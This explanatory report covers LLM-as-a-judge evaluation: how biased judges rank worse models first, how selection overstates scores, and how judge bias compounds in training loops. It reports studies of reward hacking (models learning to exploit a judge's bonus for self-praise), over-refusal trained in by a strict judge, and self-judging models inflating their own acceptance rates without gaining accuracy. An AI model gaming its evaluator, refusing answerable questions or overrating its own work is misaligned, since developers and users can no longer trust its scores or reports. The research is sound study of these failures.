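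The practitioner's advice is sound when a team monitors a single system and takes its labelled examples from that system, because the measured error rates then already include any self-preference. It is riskier when the team uses the judge to choose between models. Suppose two candidates each fail 30% of cases, and the judge wrongly passes 15% of its own model's failures but only 5% of the other's. If it makes no other errors, it adds 4.5 points to its own model's pass rate and 1.5 to the other's, so its own model appears to lead by 3 points when the two are equal. Pooling the validation data would hide this difference, because the team would see only an acceptable-sounding average of 10% of failures wrongly passed. The team would need to measure that rate for each candidate separately, with enough failures from each for a reliable estimate.

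## How a judge's errors lead to choosing the wrong model

Suppose model A answers 70% of a test's questions correctly and model B answers 66%. A judge marks 90% of the right answers as correct, but also 20% of the wrong ones. A's reported score is then 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69.0%, and B's is 0.66 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.20 = 66.2%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.8, but A still ranks first.

Now suppose the judge rejects only 70% of B's wrong answers, for instance because B was trained on text that the judge generated. B's score rises to 0.66 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.30 = 69.6%, and a developer who relies on the judge chooses B, the worse model.

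### Equal and unequal error rates

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. The reported score is pt + (1 − p)f. If t and f are the same for both models, then

reported gap = (t − f) × true gap

In the example t − f is 0.7, so the judge reports 70% of any true gap. As long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the better model keeps the higher expected score. If f differs between the models, a second term appears:

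reported gap = (t − f_A)(p_A − p_B) − (1 − p_B)(f_B − f_A)

The first term is 2.8 points and the second is 0.34 × 0.10 = 3.4 points, so B leads by 0.6 points in the judge's scores. The judge ranks B above A once it accepts more than about 28% of B's wrong answers, compared with 20% of A's. If B were right 69% of the time instead of 66%, a difference of just over 2 points between those rates would be enough to put B ahead.

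A longer test affects the two kinds of error differently. The table shows the chance that A gets the higher score, assuming all answers are independent.

| Questions | Perfect judge | Equal error rates | Judge more lenient to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 66% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 91% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.2% |

If a judge makes errors at the same rate for both models, the gap between their scores shrinks, and the developer needs about twice as many questions to be as confident in the choice as with a perfect judge. If the rates differ enough that the worse model scores higher, adding questions makes the developer more likely to choose it.

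Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove a general version of the equal-rates result. If a judge marks answers right or wrong, has the same error rates for every candidate, and fails wrong answers more often than right ones, then enough data will recover the true ranking, but not the true scores. This still holds if a judge treats its own answers differently, provided there are at least two such judges and four candidates.

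The guarantee disappears when the judge uses three or more score levels. Suppose answers can be bad (1), fair (2) or good (3). The judge gives 80% of A's answers a 1 and the rest a 2, and it gives 60% of B's answers a 1 and the rest a 3. If the judge is accurate, B is better, with an average of 1.8 against 1.2. But the same scores could come from a judge that scores bad and good answers correctly and gives 80% of fair ones a 1 and the rest a 2. In that case, all of A's answers are fair, and A is better, with a true average of 2 against B's 1.8. Each judge uses the scale the same way for both models, and collecting more scores from the same judge would not show which explanation is correct. Vossler and colleagues note that the order can still be clear when candidates' scores are very different, or when a developer has good outside evidence about how the judge uses its scale.

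### Quality plus bias in pairwise judging

A biased pairwise judge effectively adds its bias to each answer's quality. If q is an answer's quality on the log-odds scale, x measures a feature such as elaborate wording, and c is the strength of the judge's preference for that feature, the judge compares answers on q + cx. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model recovers only this sum, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues call the result the naive ranking. It puts a worse answer B above a better answer A whenever the difference in bias, c(x_B − x_A), is larger than the difference in quality, q_A − q_B. More comparisons don't correct this error, because they only make the estimate of q + cx more precise.

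Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer a plain answer to an elaborate one 70% of the time, a quality lead of 0.85 in log-odds. GPT-4o-mini's estimated preference for elaboration is 0.98, which reduces this lead to −0.13, so the plain answer wins only 47% of the time.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues measured how judges' errors affect selection, using sets of 30 answers to a factual question. They built each answer from true and false statements, so they knew its quality, and added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of quality. Five answers in each set were fully correct. Fifteen judges each compared every pair in both orders, for 870 verdicts per set, and the researchers counted how many of the five correct answers made the naive top five.

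Five judges distinguished good answers from bad ones reasonably well but also favoured elaboration. On average, Llama 3.1 8B's top five contained 50% of the best answers, compared with 56% for GPT-4o-mini, 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 64% for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and 80% for DeepSeek-chat. A majority vote over the two orders didn't help.

Most of the stronger judges made no mistakes. Seven of them, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five answers every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 found 93% and Phi-4, a small open model, found 86%. The fifteenth judge, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, found 12%, worse than picking at random. The perfect scores come from only one to three sets per judge, and the best answers were clearly better than the rest, so these judges could still show a bias when the answers are closer in quality.

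The test concerns single answers, as when a developer picks training examples or the best of several outputs. When a judge compares whole models, averaging over many questions removes the effect of accidental differences in wording, but not the effect of a style that appears in all of a model's answers.

### Why an accurate judge can rank models badly

In the opening example, the judge that chooses B is right about 87% of A's answers and 83% of B's. A much weaker judge might accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. It is right only about 57% of the time, yet it ranks A first if the test has enough questions. Its scores for the two models differ by only 0.4 points, so 95% confidence in that ranking requires roughly 80,000 questions. The usual accuracy figure doesn't show which models benefit from a judge's errors.

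Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested this distinction with 48 judges. Eight were reward models, and the rest were ten general models with four grading prompts each. The judges scored the answers of 63 models to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes in Chatbot Arena. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

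The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B, reached a τ of 0.83, so it ordered about one pair of models in twelve differently from the voters. Fine-tuned judges did well for their size. URM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, reached 0.82, level with GPT-4o and just ahead of Llama 3.1 405B. But the judges with the highest accuracy on RewardBench, which tests verdicts on single pairs of responses, weren't always the best at ranking models. Gera and colleagues suggest that some reward models may be slightly overfitted to RewardBench, which would explain part of the mismatch.

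They also measured each judge's bias towards each model, as the difference between the win rate the judge gave it and the win rate the voters gave it. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4, ranked 27th among the human voters, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose biases varied more from model to model tended to produce worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56), as the two-model example would predict.

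Some judges exaggerated the gaps between models instead of compressing them. When people preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. Voters' differing tastes pull human win rates towards 50%, and judges may also use shortcuts to identify strong models. The study couldn't separate these explanations. Judges that exaggerated gaps tended to rank models more accurately (a correlation of 0.55), presumably because larger gaps are easier to detect.

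The human ranking is also an imperfect gold standard. People voted on similar prompts but not identical ones, and their votes reflect what they liked, which isn't always what was correct.

### Picking the best of many

A developer who compares ten checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose all ten are equally good and the judge's error on each has a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the winner's score is about 3 points too high, and its apparent lead comes entirely from luck or bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put this average at 1.03 standard deviations for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.

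If the candidates really do differ, with a standard deviation of s points, and the errors have a standard deviation of e, then for independent errors Hu and Tang's formula becomes

average overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the constant for the number of candidates. With ten candidates and s = e = 2, the overstatement is about 2.2 points. The winner is also 2.2 points better than the average candidate, so choosing by score is still worthwhile, but half of the apparent lead is false.

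Hu and Tang tested their predictions on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. The models wrote four versions at a time, and the best-scoring version replaced the current one if it scored higher. Hu and Tang then scored the chosen instructions on 600 other questions. For changes accepted in the first round, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 points when the choice was based on 16 questions, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The predicted overstatements were 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points. The predictions were less accurate for individual experiments, and some were off by several points. The tasks had known answers, so the overstatement came from the small number of questions and not from judge bias.

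Public leaderboards also overstate the top model's score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the overstatement on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly redrawing the questions and ranking the models again, and found that it ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%, which was an estimated 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

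Resampling the questions can correct for luck in which questions were chosen, but not for judge bias, because it reuses the judge's verdicts. Suppose ten models are equally good, and their scores have sampling error and judge bias, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner's score will then be about 4.4 points too high on average. Using four times as many questions halves the sampling error and reduces the overstatement to 3.4 points. Adding more questions can't reduce it below 3.1 points, because that part comes from choosing the model the judge overrates most. This part grows as more candidates are tried.

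### What a ranking formula can hide

Leaderboards usually publish one score per model, which can make the judge's verdicts look much more consistent than they are. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem on Arena-Hard Auto, the automatically judged version of Arena-Hard. Four judges compared each candidate's answers with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tested how well the five ratings predicted that verdict.

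| Judge | Variation in overall verdicts that the five ratings don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The five ratings also barely differed from one another. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the rating for correctness added little information beyond the rating for style.

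Some of the unexplained variation could be legitimate. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question at hand, but the analysis used the same formula for every question. A sensible judge could therefore look somewhat inconsistent, though it is hard to see how that could account for 90%.

Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses, counts strong preferences three times, and fits a Bradley–Terry model. After this step, the ratings explained 99.8% of the variation in overall scores. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion hides how incoherent the verdicts are. Averaging over hundreds of verdicts probably helps hide it too. If the inconsistencies are random, the ranking may be sound even though individual verdicts aren't. If the judge consistently rewards something outside the five criteria, the ranking will be just as stable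 but will measure the wrong thing.

Comparing each candidate only with a single baseline also hides one kind of inconsistency. The judge might prefer the lower-ranked of two candidates if it compared them directly, but the benchmark never makes that comparison.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate one criterion at a time. The raw scores changed a lot, but the order of the models stayed the same.

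### When a different judge picks a different winner

Running the same judge again rarely changes which model ranks first. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models) evaluate ten candidates, and repeated every verdict ten times with identical inputs. Two runs of the Gemini judge disagreed on 4.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons on average, but its top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs. Each of the other judges' top model also stayed the same across runs.

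Changing the judge made a bigger difference. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Qwen3-235B when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but lost to it under all three Claude judges. Self-preference would explain this, but the judges may also have differed in how they scored incomplete answers, since the experiment cut off candidates' answers at 2,048 tokens.

Ayyagari also listed 15 results expected from the models' reputations, such as a newer version beating an older one. The Gemini judge reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge. Of the four that Gemini reproduced but other judges did not always reproduce, one failed in a single run of one judge. For each of the other three, at least one judge usually picked the opposite winner. One of these three compared two versions of Claude Opus. The judges agreed well on AlpacaEval, where τ ranged from 0.87 to 0.96.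 On Arena-Hard, τ between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 0.42, so the two judges ranked about 13 of the 45 pairs of candidates in opposite orders.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-evaluate 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, then compared the judges' verdicts with human votes on the same answers. The human votes showed a clear winner in 23 pairs of models.

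| Judge | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | Agreement with human ranking (τ) | Clear winners that match the voters' | Pairs, out of 23, where more verdicts didn't reliably give the voters' winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 | 8 |
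| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 | 16 |

The judges in the first two rows often disagree with individual voters but still rank models much as the voters do. For these judges, 25 verdicts per pair of models were enough to find the voters' winner in 22 of the 23 pairs. For the other three judges, 26–70% of the pairs remained unresolved after up to 100 verdicts per pair, as one would expect if those judges' errors favour particular models.

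Nine models are too few for the rankings alone to prove this, since Han and Kim calculate that randomly placed disagreements could also have produced each judge's τ. The stronger evidence is that the disagreements varied with the candidates' developers. Claude Opus 4 came seventh in the votes, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth. GPT-6 Luna also strongly favoured Anthropic's models, although OpenAI developed it.

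The voters weren't necessarily right in these cases. Larger judges may give more weight to correctness than casual users do, which could explain why the two cheap judges matched the votes better. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so its poor result may not apply to its normal use.

Search engines provide a more extreme example. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compares ranking systems built on language models with "Oracle" rankers, whose quality the researchers controlled. It reports that human assessors placed a selected group of Oracle rankers above all the language-model systems, and that language-model judges completely reversed this order. A team that relied on those judges would have chosen a worse search system over a better one.

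A new version of the same judge can also rank the candidates differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a judge that has become uniformly stricter from one that now puts the answers in a different order. Adding a constant to the scores can correct for uniform strictness, but no single conversion formula can correct a changed order.

*LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro ranked models similarly when they scored the same 1,300 samples, with rank correlations of at least 0.847. The study found no family bias, in the sense that any difference was at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 3. A difference of 0.12 is small enough to ignore when models' scores are far apart, but it is 4% of the scale, as large as the true gap between models A and B.

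## What happens when the same judge is used round after round

A developer who picks the wrong model once can correct the mistake later. This is harder when the same judge also selects the next model's starting point or training data, because the judge's bias then shapes the answers it will grade. Developers create this feedback loop when they choose checkpoints by the judge's score, filter training data with the judge, or train a model directly on the score.

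### Choosing checkpoints

In each round, the developer trains a model, saves several checkpoints, has the judge score each one on held-out questions, and continues training from the highest scorer. If the judge's score is true quality plus a bonus for some stylistic feature, the highest scorer will tend to have more of that feature. The next round's checkpoints are trained from it, so they inherit the feature.

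Suppose each round produces four checkpoints, which vary around their parent with a standard deviation of 2 points in true quality and 1 point in the style bonus. By the same arithmetic as for the winner's overstated score, the chosen checkpoint is on average 1.84 points better than its parent and gets another 0.46 points from style. After five rounds, the model has improved by 9.2 points, but the judge's scores have risen by 11.5. If real improvements then become scarce and the standard deviation in quality falls to 0.5 points, each further round adds 0.23 points of quality and 0.92 points of style bonus. The judge's scores still rise by 1.15 points per round, but 80% of that rise comes from the judge's bias.

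New held-out questions don't reveal the problem, because the judge gives the same bonus on those answers too. Random judging errors don't build up this way, since the next checkpoints don't inherit them.

In *RecurSE* (2026), a method for training judges on their own evaluations, choosing a checkpoint by internal validation accuracy alone led to a late one, at step 180. Across four outside benchmarks, it scored an average of 5.41 points below the best checkpoint for each. Some of that gap may have been unavoidable, since the best checkpoint may differ between benchmarks. *PragReST* uses its training judge to pick the checkpoint as well, and takes its final results from outside benchmarks. These benchmarks can expose a bad choice only after the developer has made it.

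### Filtering training data

In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer trains the next model on the highest-scoring ones. Suppose the judge's bias makes an answer with a list twice as likely to be selected as an equally good answer without one. If each new model reproduces the mix in its training data, the odds of a list double every round. Answers with lists then grow from 20% of the total to 33%, 50%, 67% and, after four rounds, 80%. The average score rises each round, although the judge's bias and the quality of the answers stay the same.

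Using the same classifier to filter training data and to grade the resulting models can also hide what the filter removed. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes how researchers used Perspective, Google's classifier for toxic text, in both roles. Perspective flags African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content too often, so the filtered text contains less of both, and Perspective's grades can't show what is missing. The paper argues that the resulting models may serve these communities worse, but checking this would require a separate test.

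A judge can be a weaker filter than its overall correlation with true quality suggests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with true quality captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have gained by picking the best answer to each prompt. A judge can get a decent overall correlation by telling easy prompts from hard ones, but a filter has to compare answers to the same prompt. In this study, about 67% of those comparisons were ties.

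### Training directly on the score

In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores determine which of the model's answers become more probable, and the changed model then writes the next batch. This can repeat hundreds or thousands of times, so the judge's preferences can affect the model many times over.

A judge that wrongly rejects a few correct answers can teach a model to refuse similar questions it could have answered correctly. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Among the 750 training questions, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered twelve about the capitals of countries that no longer exist. A strict judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. After 120 training steps, Llama refused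 to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before training.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient version of the judge's verdicts and changed only those twelve by hand. Llama refused to give 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when all twelve were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Llama also treated former and present-day states more differently than its judges did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained on that judge's verdicts refused 89% and 5%, which is close to a rule of refusing questions about former states and answering those about present-day ones.

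Judges' errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, judges rewarded their own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. By contrast, students whose grader rewarded long answers also wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This suggests that when a judge is reused each round, biases about a kind of question or a style of answer are much more dangerous than scattered mistakes, even if both lower the judge's accuracy equally.

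Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known bias to see whether a model would learn to exploit it. The judge added 0.5 points whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. This bonus was large, since a score above 0.5 without it counted as success. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature. In the other two settings it never started, possibly because the model almost never produced the feature by chance.

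Qwen3-4B did worse on HealthBench after it learned to exploit a bonus for self-praise. It scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. But on Arena-Hard, a model trained on a different dataset scored higher when trained with the bonus (10.5) than without it (8.5). Arena-Hard's judge may also give higher scores to self-praise, so switching judges doesn't guarantee an independent check.

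### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means pushing a judge's score up until true quality stops rising or starts to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this happens in experiments at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller proxy judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model to raise a proxy's score and tracked the gold judge's score.

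They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the new model had moved from the old one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln [P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)] over the new model's answers

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If u is an answer's rank by that score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, selection makes the answer n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers gives

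KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is ln 16 − 15/16 = 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Reaching 5.9 nats takes 1,000 answers, and reaching 10 takes 60,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the formula as an upper bound. The true distance is smaller when answers tie, which happens often if a judge gives whole-number scores.

With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

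R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score improves by 0.99 when the proxy chooses from 16 answers, and the improvement peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400. With 60,000 answers the improvement falls to 1.16, even though the proxy's score for the chosen answer keeps rising.

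Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold score that optimisation could reach, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation and reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance.

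Random error alone doesn't explain why quality falls. If the proxy's error is independent of quality and both are normally distributed around zero, then

expected true quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Under this formula, a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality, though quality rises by less than the score does. Expected quality can fall as the score rises only if the proxy's errors get worse at high scores. One likely reason they would is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

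### Over-optimisation in newer judges

The reinforcement-learning formula also describes over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

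More training data helps a proxy less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the achievable improvement depends on the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy and the KL distance K:

achievable improvement ∝ √min(ln M, K), roughly

By this rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 25%. The KL distance worth using grows with the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it rises from about 8 to 12.6 nats. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Those proxies output a number, so the result may not carry over exactly to judges that write out a verdict.

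Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested judges that write their verdicts. They trained Qwen3 judges of five sizes to compare short stories, then used the judges to train other Qwen3 models to write. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on Reddit votes, agreed with the votes 79% of the time on held-out stories.

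The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writers trained by verdict-only judges reached a higher gold rating. Writers trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 rating points compared with 60 for those trained by verdict-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501.

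The most accurate version of a judge wasn't always the best one to train with. One reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced the better writing model.

These results depend heavily on the gold judge, which itself gave verdicts without reasoning and came from the same model family. When another Qwen3 model compared the best stories from each side, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to show which side's stories were better. In one setting, when the verdict-only writer's gold rating was at its highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line, a repetition that human readers are very unlikely to have wanted.

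### Models that train on their own judgments

A model can act as its own judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer out of 5, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a training pair for DPO. The updated model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

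| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench, maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
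| GSM8K, school maths problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model got better at judging as well as answering, which is the main attraction of this method. Some of the gain in win rate may come from length, since the answers became 2.3 times as long and GPT-4, which graded them, may favour longer answers. The researchers themselves also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. The model improved little at maths, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly.

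A fixed model wrote the new prompts for the loop, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when to stop training. The results therefore don't show what would happen if the model being trained made all of these decisions itself. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, but they didn't run the loop long enough to find out where.

Later methods address some of these weaknesses. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also has the model judge its own judgments, trains it on the results, and controls length to stop answers from growing. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a maths solution, because earlier methods did poorly in maths. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a simpler loop, in which the reward is the log-probability the model gives its own answer. That reward favours answers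 the model already assigns a high probability, so it should reinforce wrong answers as well as right ones.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a self-judged training loop that failed badly. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. It judged its own answers without an answer key and trained on the verdicts with DPO. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

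The error rates from one run show why the loop stalled. At the start, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so filtering with it would have raised the share of right answers from 21% to 28%. After training, it accepted 97% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones, and only 21% of the answers that passed the filter were right. Filtering then provided almost no training signal, even though the judge's higher acceptance rate looked like an improvement.

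Selection alone can produce the same effect. When a small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each problem and chose the one it rated highest, the share of chosen programs that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. This happened even though the KL divergence between the selected programs and the model's original output distribution was at most 1.84 nats.

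This failure doesn't always happen. The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so accurate models have less room for it. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where it started at 89%, the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy. When Gemma 3 12B was both model and judge, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

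### Growth over several generations

A model trained on a biased judge's choices could become the next judge and make the bias stronger. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound in a related way, through the human decisions that models influence and the text those decisions produce. It cites studies in which newer models are more biased than older ones. These comparisons can't show that a feedback loop caused the increase, because successive commercial models differ in many ways.

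The best experimental evidence is mixed. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or misanthropy, and trained each new model on its predecessor's text. With supervised fine-tuning, the trait usually persisted or faded. In a version that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, it grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs, and growth generally made the text less coherent. But no judge selected the training text in these runs, so they don't test how repeated selection by a judge would affect the trait.

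Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used DPO on pairs in which the latest model's answer always beat the original model's, much as it would with a judge that consistently favored the trait. The trait reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous model, but this growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. Restarting therefore looks like an easy precaution, although a judge's bias could still reach the model through the training data.

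Social biases can also grow. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a measure of social bias rose from 0.509 to 1.020 over repeated training on model-written text, while general language performance remained stable. The effect was stronger and steadier when the same model was updated each time. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that gaps in recommended salaries between men and women widened over several rounds. However, every round added new biased text, so repeated exposure could explain much of the growth.

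None of these experiments on repeated training followed a fine-tuned judge through several generations in which the winning model became the next judge. Yuan and colleagues came closest, but they ran few rounds and tracked only one possible bias, length. The claim that a judge's bias grows from one generation to the next is plausible, but it still rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments.

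### Outside checks

A loop can bring real gains if something other than the judge decides which answers count as successes. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and a program passes unit tests only if it gives the expected outputs, so a more convincing style doesn't help with either. Even if the model succeeds only occasionally, the check picks out those successes, and training on them makes similar ones more likely. The check must be good, because a program can pass incomplete tests and still be wrong.

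Zhou repeated the training with an outside check, rewarding answers that exactly matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's overestimate barely changed, which shows that rewarding the judge's verdict had caused the earlier inflation. Yue and Vance found larger gains with an answer key. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 65.3 to 71.4 out of 100, where "I don't know" earns 50. Most of this gain came from the model learning when not to answer. Knowledge from the answer key corrected less than one answer in a hundred on new questions, because a reward can only reinforce answers the model already gives.

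A judge can provide some of the benefit without an answer key. Zhou had the judge solve each problem before seeing the answer, then accept the answer only if it matched its own. The judge accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones, which would raise the share of right answers in the filtered data from 21% to about 96%. Using these verdicts as the reward prevented the inflation, but accuracy stayed flat. The approach requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't extend easily to essays or advice.

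For open-ended tasks, the outside check can be a fresh set of trusted labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of relabelling. In each round, a gold judge labelled the latest model's answers, and the researchers retrained the reward model on those labels and then optimised the language model again. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the newest. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the language model each round was the safest choice, because models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. The models were small, and the gold labels came from another model, so human labels might give noisier results.

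The trusted labels also need to be new. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset. With the same prompt, the judge agreed with human labels only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 software repositories.

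## Difficult tasks and answers that exploit the judge

A judge can often check a school maths answer by working it out. On harder tasks it may not be able to, because the problem is beyond its ability, the output is a whole code repository, or it never sees the documents the answer depends on. It then has to rely more on how competent the answer looks, and most current models' answers look competent even when they are wrong.

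### JudgeBench

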